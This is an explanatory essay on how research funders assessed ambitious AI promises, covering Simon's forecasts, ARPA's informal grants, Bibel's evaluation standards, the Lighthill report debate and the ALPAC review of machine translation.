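# How research funders have judged grand promises from artificial intelligence programmes

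## What a funder judges when an AI programme makes a large promise

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to understand language, learn, reason and solve problems. The field started with private money. In 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. The foundation's officers had doubts, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American support for computing. One officer pressed the applicants to widen the list of participants, and the foundation then granted $7,500. From the 1960s governments provided most of the funding, which ran to millions.

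The officers were weighing a grand promise, which is a claim, made to win support, that a research programme will produce a large and general new capability, often by a stated date. AI researchers had a particular reason to make such claims, because in its first decades the field produced little that anyone could sell and needed large, expensive computers. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the field's health therefore depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. Officials in the 1960s had good reason neither to refuse every large claim about computers, since some of that work led to the internet, nor to believe every claim about AI, since some predicted thinking machines by 1970.

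### The parts of a promise

That last expectation came from Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology who had helped to write one of the first AI programs. In a 1960 essay for a volume marking the tenth anniversary of the institute's business school, he wrote that within "much less than twenty-five years" people would have the technical capability to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". Simon was not applying for a grant, but his prediction has the same form as the promises that sponsors heard, and a funder can examine its parts separately: capability, generality, date, cost and use.

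The promise is that machines will be able to replace people at work before 1985. It covers every kind of work, and this generality is the hardest part to support, because a program that proves theorems in logic is only weak evidence that a machine could run a personnel department. Simon expected faster progress on the brain's problem-solving and information-handling abilities, and said he would be surprised if nobody had duplicated them within a decade. He thought eyes, hands and legs would take longer.

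His forecast does not estimate what the research would cost. He was much more careful about the cost of machines relative to people and about how people would use the machines. The forecast of capability, he wrote, "says nothing of how we shall use them". He reasoned from comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it. If computers do arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but take dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers are faster than both.

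In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) judged that this economic side of Simon's essay had held up remarkably well. He was less kind about the duplication of the brain. Nobody had achieved it in the 1970s, and whether anyone had by 2002 depended on what counted as "duplicating". A funder who accepted or rejected the whole essay would have been partly wrong. A funder would also have needed a definition of "duplicating", because nobody can hold a programme to an undefined capability.

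### Hype, and ambition that admits its uncertainty

Hype is a claim stronger than the evidence offered for it, whether or not its author believes it. A large promise is not necessarily hype. In March 1960 the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, which set out a vision about as large as Simon's. People and computers would work in so close a partnership that it would "think as no human brain has ever thought". But Licklider (1960) handled the uncertainty differently from Simon. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but he added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500".

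He also acknowledged that the equipment did not exist and nobody had written the programs. He listed what was needed, including larger memories and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. For evidence, he had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He warned that this sample of one was inadequate.

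Licklider gave a range of 10 to 500 years without odds, which is too wide to test. A funder could still hold him to the five years and to the list of missing parts. Time-sharing did arrive quickly. By 1967 about 20 firms were competing to sell it, in an industry worth $20 million.

A speech that Simon wrote with his colleague Allen Newell in 1957 is a test case for how a funder should judge a promise that misses its date and comes true decades later. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the speech's four predictions. The first three were that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The fourth was that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or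 of qualitative statements. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that psychologists and mathematicians criticised the speech heavily.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the prediction's deadline of 1967. As for the theorem, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. The prediction no longer looks foolish as a statement about what computers can do, although a strict reader may object that a person and a machine found the proof together.

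Simon's predictions were still hype. He told his audience that successful programs of the relevant kind were "still very few", and the best he could report about chess was that several computers knew the rudiments. Nothing that happened in 1997 or 2026 makes that evidence stronger. Critics who took the failures of 1967 as proof that no machine would ever do these things also reasoned badly, because a missed deadline doesn't show that something is impossible.

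Probably the most important point for a funder is that Simon and Newell predicted what computers would do, while a funder pays for a particular programme. They favoured programs that manipulate symbols according to coded rules, but Claude is a neural network trained on data. A sponsor who backed their laboratory in 1957 to get the theorem would have waited 69 years and then received it from a different kind of system built by somebody else.

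### When funders judge, and which funders

Funders can judge a programme at three stages. In prior review, officials or their advisers assess a proposal before granting money or computing time. In interim review, they examine a running programme and may continue, redirect or stop it. In final evaluation, they establish what the programme achieved after it has ended. The evidence improves at each stage, but funders have less power to act on it, since by the final evaluation the money has already been spent.

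Interim review carries the risk that the funder's standard will change during the project. The Stanford Research Institute set up an AI centre in 1966 and soon committed to building a robot, Shakey. The work produced lasting results in planning and machine vision, but the National Research Council found that changes in the funder's expectations exposed the centre to substantial criticism.

The judgment also depends on the kind of funder. A research council, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) or Britain's Science Research Council, exists to support science in general and relies on peer review, the assessment of a proposal or result by researchers in the same or a nearby field. At the NSF, peer review worked well for individual projects but was less likely to produce support for large teams, and the NSF also had to consider spreading its grants across the country. A military agency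 can ignore geography and concentrate its money, but it must be able to tell the politicians who oversee it how the work helps defence. An industry ministry, such as Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, funds research in the hope of strengthening the country's firms.

The newest kind of funder grants computing time, as machine hours or cloud credit, instead of or alongside money. Such a grant is called an allocation, and the machine's capacity sets a hard limit on how much the funder can give. Support in kind is not new. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a history of American military computing research, describes MOSIS, a subsidised chip-making service of the 1980s. Researchers sent in designs and, for a few hundred dollars, got working chips back within two months.

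### ARPA's handshake

The military agency that funded early American AI did very little formal judging. The United States founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, to prevent further technological surprises. In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research and put Licklider in charge. The office reportedly helped ARPA spend more on AI than the rest of the world combined, with most of the money going to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford.

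The office did not use peer review. A programme manager who liked an idea needed approval only from the head of the office and the director of ARPA. Managers could take unsolicited proposals and award block grants lasting several years. Sometimes the office approached researchers first. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, historians quoted by the Good Science Project, describe how Licklider might telephone a researcher and ask if he or she would like to do a project. Communications of the ACM describes this arrangement as support without formal competitive review or any commitment to specific deliverables.

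Project MAC began at MIT in 1963. ARPA justified it to the military as research on command and control, though Licklider wanted a much broader project that would develop a new way of thinking about computers. About a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, or roughly $770,000, went to AI "with few specific objectives", according to the National Research Council.

ARPA did some review. It hired managers with research experience in the fields they funded, and once a year it gathered its contractors to present and debate their results. A manager who attended could learn a good deal about who was making progress. In effect ARPA bet on people, and it relied on the judgment of the official who chose them. *ARPA and SCI* warns that such a system, done badly, becomes a slush fund for a closed circle of grantees whose technology is always supposedly about to arrive. Licklider had taught at MIT before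 he joined ARPA, sent MIT a great deal of money, and later went back there to run Project MAC.

The results do not show whether this was a good way to choose. The same office funded time-sharing, computer graphics and the beginnings of the internet, where the optimists turned out to be right or even too timid. It also funded AI, where the methods of the day failed to achieve what Simon had forecast. Its informal system cannot have distinguished sound promises from unsound ones very reliably, though a sponsor that funds many projects may not need it to if a few succeed on a large enough scale.

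Informal funding agreements became less common after 1969. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the military to funding research of direct and apparent military use, and Lawrence Roberts, the new head of the computing office, gave AI its own budget line. The main laboratories continued to receive money, but funders now demanded interim reports and tangible results.

### Four ways to judge a programme

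A funder that asks for results needs standards to judge them by. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel (1992) set out four, each named after a profession, while assessing Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. He admired the project and declared it an outstanding success.

The accountant uses the original plan as a checklist and works out what share of the targets the programme met. Bibel thought this rather meaningless for large-scale basic research, and noted that a team may drop a target for good reasons. The journalist compares the results with what the public expected, whatever the source of those expectations. They can differ by country, as they did between the Japanese and American press. The economist measures economic impact, which for basic research may take many years to appear.

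Bibel preferred the scientist's way, which is to estimate the net effect, or the difference between what happened with the programme and what would have happened without it. He counted machines and publications, but also changes in the research community and in other countries. This is the only one of the four ways that isolates what the programme caused. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme, so an evaluator has to imagine it, and one who favours the programme may underestimate how much would have been achieved anyway.

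An invented case shows how far the four can diverge. Suppose an industry ministry spends £100 million over eight years on a programme called Harbour, which promises software that can read any shipping document in any language and clear the cargo without a clerk. The team meets 18 of the plan's 20 targets, which are mostly processing speeds, vocabulary sizes and dates for prototypes. Newspapers had reported that ports would soon need no clerks, but the finished software can read only one type of document in three languages, and the clerks are still at work. By the final year, firms have earned or saved £15 million with it. A laboratory abroad was building similar software and would have finished two years after Harbour. Harbour also trained 200 engineers, about half of whom would otherwise have gone into other trades.

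The accountant reports 90 per cent and calls Harbour a success. The journalist calls it a flop. The economist finds a loss of £85 million so far and wants to look again in ten years. The scientist credits Harbour with a two-year head start and about 100 extra engineers, which is a real but modest gain. Without the foreign laboratory, the scientist's verdict would be much more favourable, but the other three would not change.

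None of the 20 targets behind the accountant's 90 per cent concerned clearing cargo without a clerk, which is what the ministry thought it was buying. Whoever writes the checklist decides how much of the promise it covers, and the general part is the easiest to leave out. ARPA's early grants to AI had the opposite defect. They came with no promised deliverables, so an accountant would have had nothing to count.

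### The cases in order

| Years | Case | Funder or sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 to 1969 | ARPA's computing office supports AI with little formal review | US military agency |
| 1966 | The ALPAC committee reports on machine translation, and American funding for it dries up | US Department of Defense, NSF and CIA |
| 1971 to 1976 | Speech Understanding Research programme | ARPA (DARPA) |
| 1973 | The mathematician James Lighthill reports sceptically on AI | Britain's Science Research Council |
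| 1981 to 1992 | Fifth Generation project, from published plan to Bibel's evaluation | Japan's industry ministry |
| 1983 to 1993 | Strategic Computing programme | DARPA |
| 2020s | Public computing programmes grant researchers and firms access to computers for AI work | Allocators of computing time |

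## The Lighthill report and the verdict of an outside scientist

The committees of Britain's Science Research Council already reviewed individual proposals, but by 1971 the council was receiving so many applications for AI research, from so many disciplines, that it also wanted a view of the whole field. On 20 September 1971 its chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, who had never worked in AI, to ask for one. Lighthill was Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge and a former director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment. He had founded the study of how moving air makes sound, and had held back his first paper on it for 16 months to rewrite it for aircraft engine designers.

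Many accounts blame Lighthill's report for the first AI winter, a sharp fall in AI funding and in confidence in the field. The report is also a test of judging research by what it does for an established science or industry. Lighthill applied this standard to each kind of AI work and thought poorly of work that did little for either.

### How the council chose its judge

The council was worried partly about money. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that it feared British AI research was not delivering the promised results. The two main centres, at the universities of Edinburgh and Sussex, were pressing for expensive American computers. Edinburgh wanted a PDP-10, the machine that most American AI researchers used.

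The council was also worried about Edinburgh itself. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker, had started the AI group there in 1963 and persuaded the psychologist Richard Gregory and the chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins to join him. Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots, while the other two wanted to use computers to understand the mind. Howe, who took over Gregory's research group, recounts in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the founders' relations grew steadily worse and that Gregory left in 1970. Howe says the council knew of the discord and reacted by inviting Lighthill to review the field.

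Lighthill was independent of AI but less independent of the council. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), based partly on Lighthill's papers, shows that the council gave this apparently independent report a preliminary steer. Bushell calls the steer "quite strong" and says it concerned the findings the council expected.

Lighthill spent 39 days on the work and charged £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in all. He read the literature, wrote to specialists in computing, neurobiology and linguistics, and talked to some of them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) presented his survey as a lay person's view after two months of study, and he expected it to help other lay people on the council before they turned to specialist reports.

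Lighthill made no costed recommendations because he assumed that the council's boards and committees would make the decisions. The published version also left out all his comments on particular British research, so readers could not see what he had told the council about the laboratories whose grants were at stake.

The council published the survey in 1973 with replies from four scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, *Lighthill Report*, 1973). Michie and Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote against Lighthill. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with him, and Longuet-Higgins said he disagreed on only one point. John McCarthy of Stanford, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, criticised the survey separately.

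### Automation, robots and the brain

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories according to its long-term purpose.

| Category | Purpose | Examples | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Advanced Automation | Replace people in specific tasks | Reading printed characters, recognising speech, assembling products, working out chemical structures | Respectable progress, but less than researchers had hoped |
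| B: Bridge activity, or Building Robots | Mimic human abilities without replacing people in useful work | Stacking blocks by hand and eye, playing chess, conversing about a table-top world | Even more disappointing, with no agreed reason for doing it |
| C: Computer-based studies of the central nervous system | Explain how brains and minds work | Models of the cerebellar cortex, visual memory and the use of language | Respectable progress, mostly of benefit to psychology |

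In this scheme, a "robot" could be a program without a body, such as one that talked about imaginary blocks, and this made the boundaries hard to apply. Michie pointed out that computer chess fell into category B while a robot that packed parcels fell into category A. But McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, thought that Lighthill had put chess in category A. Sutherland complained that he could not tell which researchers Lighthill had in mind for category B, which a council would need to know to fund one category and not another.

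Lighthill's idea of a bridge may have come from Michie. In a 1964 survey of British computing, Michie had drawn advanced computer science and brain research as the two ends of a dumb-bell, joined by a bridge with a question mark on it. Agar thinks the two pictures are so similar that Lighthill must have based his on Michie's, directly or indirectly.

### Whether AI had an aim of its own

Lighthill's case against category B has five steps:

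1. Automation and brain research each have a clear aim, and each has more in common with its neighbouring subjects than with the other.
2. Building robots is worth funding only for what it contributes to automation and brain research.
3. In 25 years it has contributed little.
4. The combinatorial explosion, which is the very fast growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger, stands in the way of general-purpose programs.
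5. AI research should therefore attach itself to the fields that will use it.

Hardly anyone disputed that automation and brain research have clear aims. The critics mainly objected that category B has one too. Sutherland kept the letter B but made it stand for basic research. He wrote that its purpose was to discover which mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour and to state the general principles behind them. It did not matter whether a brain used those mechanisms or whether they were the cheapest way to do a job.

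Michie made the same point with an analogy. Aerodynamics is the bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight, and nobody would give that role to the building of wind tunnels, which engineers use to test aerodynamic theories. Robots, he argued, were test equipment for a theory of intelligence, although he admitted that the theory was still primitive. McCarthy added that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver, so chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. In *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), his notes for a debate with Lighthill, McCarthy complained that the report did not recognise this view of AI "even as a proposition to be refuted".

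The critics were right about this, because Lighthill gave no reason why a general study of intelligence could not be a science in its own right, though his conclusion depends on that claim. If the study has its own aim, failing to help automation or neurobiology counts against it no more than the same failure would count against pure mathematics.

The council also needed to know whether there were general principles of intelligence to find, since having an aim is not enough to deserve a grant. This was probably the real disagreement between the two sides. Needham thought Lighthill suspected there were none. He pointed to one exception, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael that gives conditions under which a search guided by an estimate of the remaining distance is certain to find the shortest route, but he doubted there was much more to find. Longuet-Higgins was more hopeful. Reading an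 aunt's handwriting and planning a chess attack both seemed to him to need the same general skill of bringing together a wide range of knowledge very quickly. He agreed with most of Lighthill's report, but thought AI had a place for studies of such recurring problems.

### What category B had produced

Lighthill cited failures in several kinds of work. Hand-eye machines needed a great deal of computer time to distinguish everyday objects of very different shapes. General problem-solving programs did badly on actual problems. After 25 years of effort, the best chess programs played at the level of English county club players, and masters beat them easily.

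He also compared these results with what researchers had promised. Sutherland thought the comparison irrelevant, because a wild forecast does not reduce the merit of the work that followed. Lighthill had anticipated this objection and pointed out that respected scientists were still making such forecasts in letters to him in 1972. They wrote that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge might be possible in the 1980s, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Both men had a point, since a record of failed forecasts is a reason to discount new ones from the same field but does not help a funder value the results the field has already produced.

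Defenders of category B said that its most useful products were programming tools. Sutherland credited it with list processing, which spares programmers from working out in advance how much storage their data will need. Needham, who knew the history of computing better, wrote that many of the ideas were older than AI or had arisen elsewhere, though AI researchers had done excellent work in packaging them. McCarthy, who had created LISP, the best-known list-processing language, conceded that the ideas other fields had borrowed "might have been but weren't developed without AI in mind".

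Nobody in the exchange could settle this question about net effect. LISP existed because somebody had wanted to do AI research, and we can only guess how long something similar would otherwise have taken to appear.

A program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, was the awkward case for Lighthill. It held a typed conversation about blocks on an imaginary table, carried out instructions and queried those that were impossible or ambiguous. Lighthill admired the thesis so much that he added a postscript about it. Some researchers had told him that it revived their faith in AI as a single field. He disagreed because he thought its main contribution was to the psychology of language, which belonged in category C. He also noted that the program needed a large computer, conversed slowly and dealt with only a very small world.

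Sutherland replied that Winograd had relied on ten years of category B work, including PLANNER, a programming language developed by a colleague. If Sutherland was right, Lighthill's example counts against his own argument. Lighthill had said that category B should be judged by what it contributed to the other two categories, and he thought Winograd's program, which was category B work, had helped to give the psychology of language a new direction.

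### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill made a stronger case when he explained why general-purpose programs had disappointed. He described the combinatorial explosion as growth in the number of ways a program can group its items of knowledge. A program can form 1,023 different groups from 10 facts and 1,048,575 from 20, and each extra fact roughly doubles the total.

Sutherland described the same problem as a search for a path. If a program has *n* choices at every step and needs *r* steps to reach its goal, it faces *n*^*r* possible paths. With three choices at each step, there are 9 paths after two steps, 243 after five, 59,049 after ten and about 3.5 billion after twenty. A faster computer makes little difference. A machine a thousand times faster can search only six steps further in the same time, because six more steps multiply the number of paths by 729 and seven more by 2,187.

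Researchers dealt with the explosion by using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing success. Needham gave the example of looking for a letter from the Science Research Council in the file marked SRC. If a heuristic eliminates one of the three choices at every step, a search of twenty steps has about a million paths, more than 3,000 times fewer than without it. But this only slows the growth, and at forty steps the program faces about a trillion paths.

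Lighthill observed that the programs' heuristics came from people. The best chess programs scored positions with a formula that human players had worked out, and the computer contributed "speed, reliability and biddability", so he concluded that the intelligence was human. He also thought it unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn and organise a large body of knowledge for itself before the end of the century.

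The replies to this were good, though not decisive. Sutherland said that the purpose of category B was to work out how to express knowledge as heuristics, and that Lighthill's pessimism about large bodies of knowledge was "almost an act of faith". McCarthy said that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, although some had been briefly over-optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems. He also corrected Lighthill on chess, where experiments had shown that choosing which moves to examine mattered even more than the scoring formula. Programs usually went wrong because they had never examined the right line of play.

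The arithmetic shows that blind search fails on large problems and that faster machines alone will not make a weak method work. Lighthill had no proof that good general heuristics were impossible, but Sutherland admitted that he saw no solution yet to the problem of making a program create its own. The sensible response for a funder was to ask applicants how their programs performed as the problem grew. Success at stacking five blocks is weak evidence that a program can handle a warehouse, so results at several sizes would have been much more informative than another small demonstration.

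### Tying research to its uses

Lighthill noticed that programs did well when their programmers had built in a lot of detailed knowledge about a subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the possible structures of a molecule from mass spectrometer readings. He also held AI to the standard of ordinary engineering, such as the automatic landing system that Smith's Aviation had built with classical control methods. The system landed aircraft better than people did, and the licensing authority had certified it after demanding a failure rate below 1 in 10 million.

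He concluded from this that automation researchers should move closer to control engineers and particular industries, and brain modellers closer to psychologists and neurobiologists. He expected AI to split along these lines over the next 25 years, whatever anyone decided. He approved of a £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly because it was closely tied to a practical problem.

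McCarthy thought the comparison with landing systems unfair. Conventional methods work at an airport because radio signals show exactly where the aircraft is and the runway is guaranteed to be clear. A system that had to find a dirt strip by sight, tell it apart from roads and avoid the cows on it would need AI. Sutherland argued more generally that someone whose job is automation has a duty to find the cheapest solution, which may be intellectually dull, and has no time to develop general tools. He warned that without basic research, both applied automation and brain modelling would run short of new ideas and trained people.

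DENDRAL also supports Lighthill's policy less than it appears to. It shows that a program needs knowledge of chemistry, but not that chemists are the best people to discover how a computer should represent knowledge. McCarthy regarded that as one of the main unsolved problems of AI, and it arises in every subject.

Agar's explanation is that Lighthill already held this policy when he began the report. Throughout his career Lighthill believed that the best research was tightly coupled to practical problems, and he had promoted this view in applied mathematics long before he read anything about AI. The principle may still be right, but the report is weaker evidence for it than it would have been if Lighthill had started without it.

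### The exchange about turbulence

The dispute reached television in 1973, when the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill argued against Michie, Gregory and McCarthy before an invited audience. The programme was titled *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*.

McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, recalled an exchange with Lighthill that did not appear in the broadcast. McCarthy had tried to defend AI's slow progress by comparing it with research on turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids. Physicists had studied turbulence for 100 years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, an authority on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence, which left McCarthy "completely floored". McCarthy added that other specialists did not give up and had since made considerable advances.

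McCarthy's earlier account is milder. In a letter to the BBC's producer, McCarthy (1974) remembered Lighthill saying that hydrodynamics was "to some extent played out". McCarthy wrote the letter within about a year of the debate and the other account 17 years after it, so the milder wording is probably closer to what Lighthill said. McCarthy also told the producer that the editing had been fair, apart from this omission.

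In either version, he had found a useful way to check a reviewer's judgement. Viewers who heard Lighthill's opinion of his own subject could have judged how readily he gave up on a science. A funder can do the same by asking an outside reviewer to apply the proposed standard to a field the reviewer knows well. If the standard would also have closed down work that turned out to be valuable, it may be too strict.

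### What an outsider could and could not see

There were good reasons to want an outsider. Lighthill argued that scientists who depend on military agencies tend to avoid disagreeing in public, hoping to increase the total money available, and he thought a poorer country such as Britain could not afford this. Many of the people in Britain who knew AI well also wanted grants for it, and Michie used his reply to the report to argue for buying PDP-10s.

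The council also had advice from specialists, but their judgment was not careful either. In 1972 a panel of computer professionals recommended special encouragement for the machine-oriented part of AI. Longuet-Higgins, who worked in the field, thought the panel's reasoning was poor. It had grouped several topics as machine intelligence because none seemed to require the study of human thought, and he remarked that the same was true of analytical chemistry.

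But Lighthill's inexperience did real damage to his report. Michie made several complaints about how he had worked:

- He did not ask the leading American researchers for their views, although the field had begun in the United States and American work was at least 20 times as large as British work. Their names appear in his acknowledgements because he had read their papers.
- He gave too few sources and references for other people to check his opinions.
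- He visited Edinburgh but did not ask to see the experimental work on robots.

Michie had a laboratory to defend, but these complaints are about procedure and would be serious whoever made them. The last complaint is the most surprising, because by 1973 the Edinburgh group had a robot, Freddy II, that could assemble objects from a heap of parts, and "Building Robots" was the activity Lighthill rated lowest. He also suggested that men might build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. Sutherland answered that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the science.

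McCarthy, an expert who was willing to criticise the field, could be more precise than Lighthill. He wrote that "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed", and then listed the faults he saw in AI research. Researchers too often made a computer do something new and published the result without explaining how the program worked. They kept to theories that existing mathematics could express. Every so often somebody published predictions based on a new general scheme for intelligence, and McCarthy asked such people to express their hopes "in a more guarded form". His list would probably have been more useful to the council than Lighthill's categories, because a reviewer can look for each fault in a particular proposal. But he wrote it in answer to Lighthill, and might not have been so candid without the provocation.

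The two sides also disagreed less about money than about philosophy. Sutherland defended basic AI research most fully, yet he thought much of the British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He advised the council not to spend a sum such as £1 million immediately. He wanted it to send young scientists to the United States, buy a PDP-10 computer and support any really capable person for five to seven years. Michie rejected this low opinion of British AI and referred the council to an American expert's assessment of his own unit. Needham warned that either ending support for AI or giving it privileged access to money would be disastrous, because the label covered work too varied for any single policy.

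The council's steering of Lighthill is harder to excuse than his inexperience, which he admitted on the first page. A funder may tell a reviewer what worries it, but readers will give a report more weight if it appears independent than if it appears to confirm what the funder already thought. If the council had published its instructions alongside the report, readers could have taken them into account.

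### The dispute over a 1970s AI winter

People who worked in British AI remember the report as a disaster. Bundy, who had arrived at Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, writes in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it led to a drastic reduction in funding across the world. Howe describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics, and a lesser one in the United States, that lasted for a decade. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up. None of the three gives funding figures.

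Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM presents contrary evidence. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, had a special interest group for AI called SIGART. The group had 1,241 members when the report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of what are usually considered the worst years of the winter, it had about 3,500. The association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so AI was becoming a larger part of computer science. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

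These figures rule out a general loss of interest in AI, at least in the United States. They do not measure funding, because society membership was cheap and a student could join in 1976 without a grant. Haigh accepts that the few laboratories with large contracts may well have suffered while the wider field grew. Many of the people who later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs came from those laboratories, which could explain why people in the field remember a winter. The figures are also of little use for judging Britain, where the evidence of a setback is stronger.

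The Mansfield Amendment, a legal limit on military research, is another likely cause of what happened in the United States. It was part of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which took effect almost two years before Flowers wrote to Lighthill, although Haigh dates the limit to 1973, the year the report appeared. The amendment required projects paid for from one year's research funds to have a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Some projects failed this test, according to GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a review by Congress's auditors at Senator Mansfield's request.

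The U.S. Congress soon relaxed the strict wording in at least one area. A law passed in October 1970 let the department pay for contractors' independent research if the Secretary of Defense saw "a potential relationship" to a military function. McCarthy recalled that Congress later dropped the amendment, but he thought it had already pushed the department towards short-range projects. He said people still referred to one major American institution's earlier projects, while its later ones had "sunk without a trace". He doubted that the Lighthill report had done much harm except to Britain's competitive position.

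Lighthill may have made American officials more sceptical, as Howe and Bundy suggest, but the pressure for practical results in the United States began before his report and came from American politics. The dates therefore do not fit the claim that his report alone caused a worldwide AI winter.

### Edinburgh after the report

Haigh goes much further, writing that the council commissioned the report with "the specific intent of justifying the withdrawal of funding" from Michie's laboratory. Agar, whose archival study Haigh cites, is more cautious. He shows that the council steered the report, but he attributes Lighthill's criticisms mainly to Lighthill's own belief in practical research. Howe's recollection that the council was reacting to the quarrels at Edinburgh lends Haigh some support. Agar's account is still safer, because neither the council's worries about the laboratory nor its steering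 of the report proves that it had already decided to withdraw the funding.

Edinburgh reorganised its AI research at least as much because of internal conflicts as because of the report. The university had already tried a new structure after Gregory left, but the senior staff kept quarrelling. It then set up a committee under Norman Feather, which consulted widely and recommended in 1974 that AI research should continue. The university created a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and put Michie in a separate research unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex.

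Williams (2024), who wrote a history of AI at Edinburgh, calls the years that followed "a lean time" for British AI. By 1979 the new department had only four academic staff. Lighthill was not solely responsible, since two of its leading theorists moved to the university's computer science department that year. The AI department still produced Edinburgh Prolog, David Warren's logic-based programming language, which strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. It also began teaching AI to undergraduates. Its staff grew from 4 to 15 after 1983 with help from the Alvey programme, a government scheme for information technology.

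The report probably made a bad situation at Edinburgh worse, but nobody has shown by how much. Without it, Gregory would still have left, Michie and Longuet-Higgins would probably have separated, and the council would still have hesitated over the cost of American computers. But a department with more money might have hired more people during the 1970s, and other British universities might have been readier to start AI groups.

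The council looked at the question again in 1982, asking for a view of British AI from Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, whom Lighthill had thanked for help with the original survey. Among other things, they recommended that Edinburgh receive a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities". Needham had broadly sided with Lighthill in 1973 but had never wanted the council to abandon AI, so this was less of a reversal than it might seem.

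When John Kingman, by then the council's chairman, wrote to him in October 1982, Lighthill defended his record. He claimed that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", and he noted that Michie had "moved to the sidelines". His evident satisfaction about Michie fits Haigh's account, but a letter written 11 years later cannot establish what Flowers intended in 1971. The reviewers' recommendations do not settle whether Edinburgh had flourished either. Their proposal to expand the department suggests that they thought well of it, but their call for a significant upgrading suggests that it lacked what it needed.

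## Shared tests in machine translation and speech recognition

Nobody in the dispute over Lighthill's report had run competing programs on the same problems and counted the results. A shared test does this by giving every system the same task, data and scoring rule. A demonstration is a staged showing of a system, usually under conditions its builders chose.

The quality of a machine translation depends heavily on the text being translated. On 7 January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated simple Russian sentences into English. The organisers had selected the sentences in advance. One came out as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil". Ten years later, four newer systems translated an ordinary Russian article about space biology. One turned guinea pigs into "the maritime piglets", and two printed "onion/bow" in a list of plants and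 left the reader to choose. A sponsor who compared only the English might have thought that the field had gone backwards, although the newer systems were translating a much harder text.

Both samples appear in *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of ALPAC, a committee that advised the American government on machine translation. The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

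### A committee on machine translation

The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation had paid for research on machine translation for about a decade. In October 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) held its first meeting the following April.

John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. The other members were the psychologist John Carroll and the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, both of Harvard, the linguists Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett, David Hays of the RAND Corporation, and the computer scientist Alan Perlis of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Hockett resigned before the others wrote the report. Oettinger and Hays had worked on machine translation themselves, so the committee had inside knowledge of the field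 it was judging, which Lighthill lacked.

The committee accepted two reasons for an agency to fund such research: the field was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or the work clearly promised to save money soon, improve performance or meet an operational need. It found that the agencies' aims had mostly been practical, so it studied translation as a whole to see whether machines would help.

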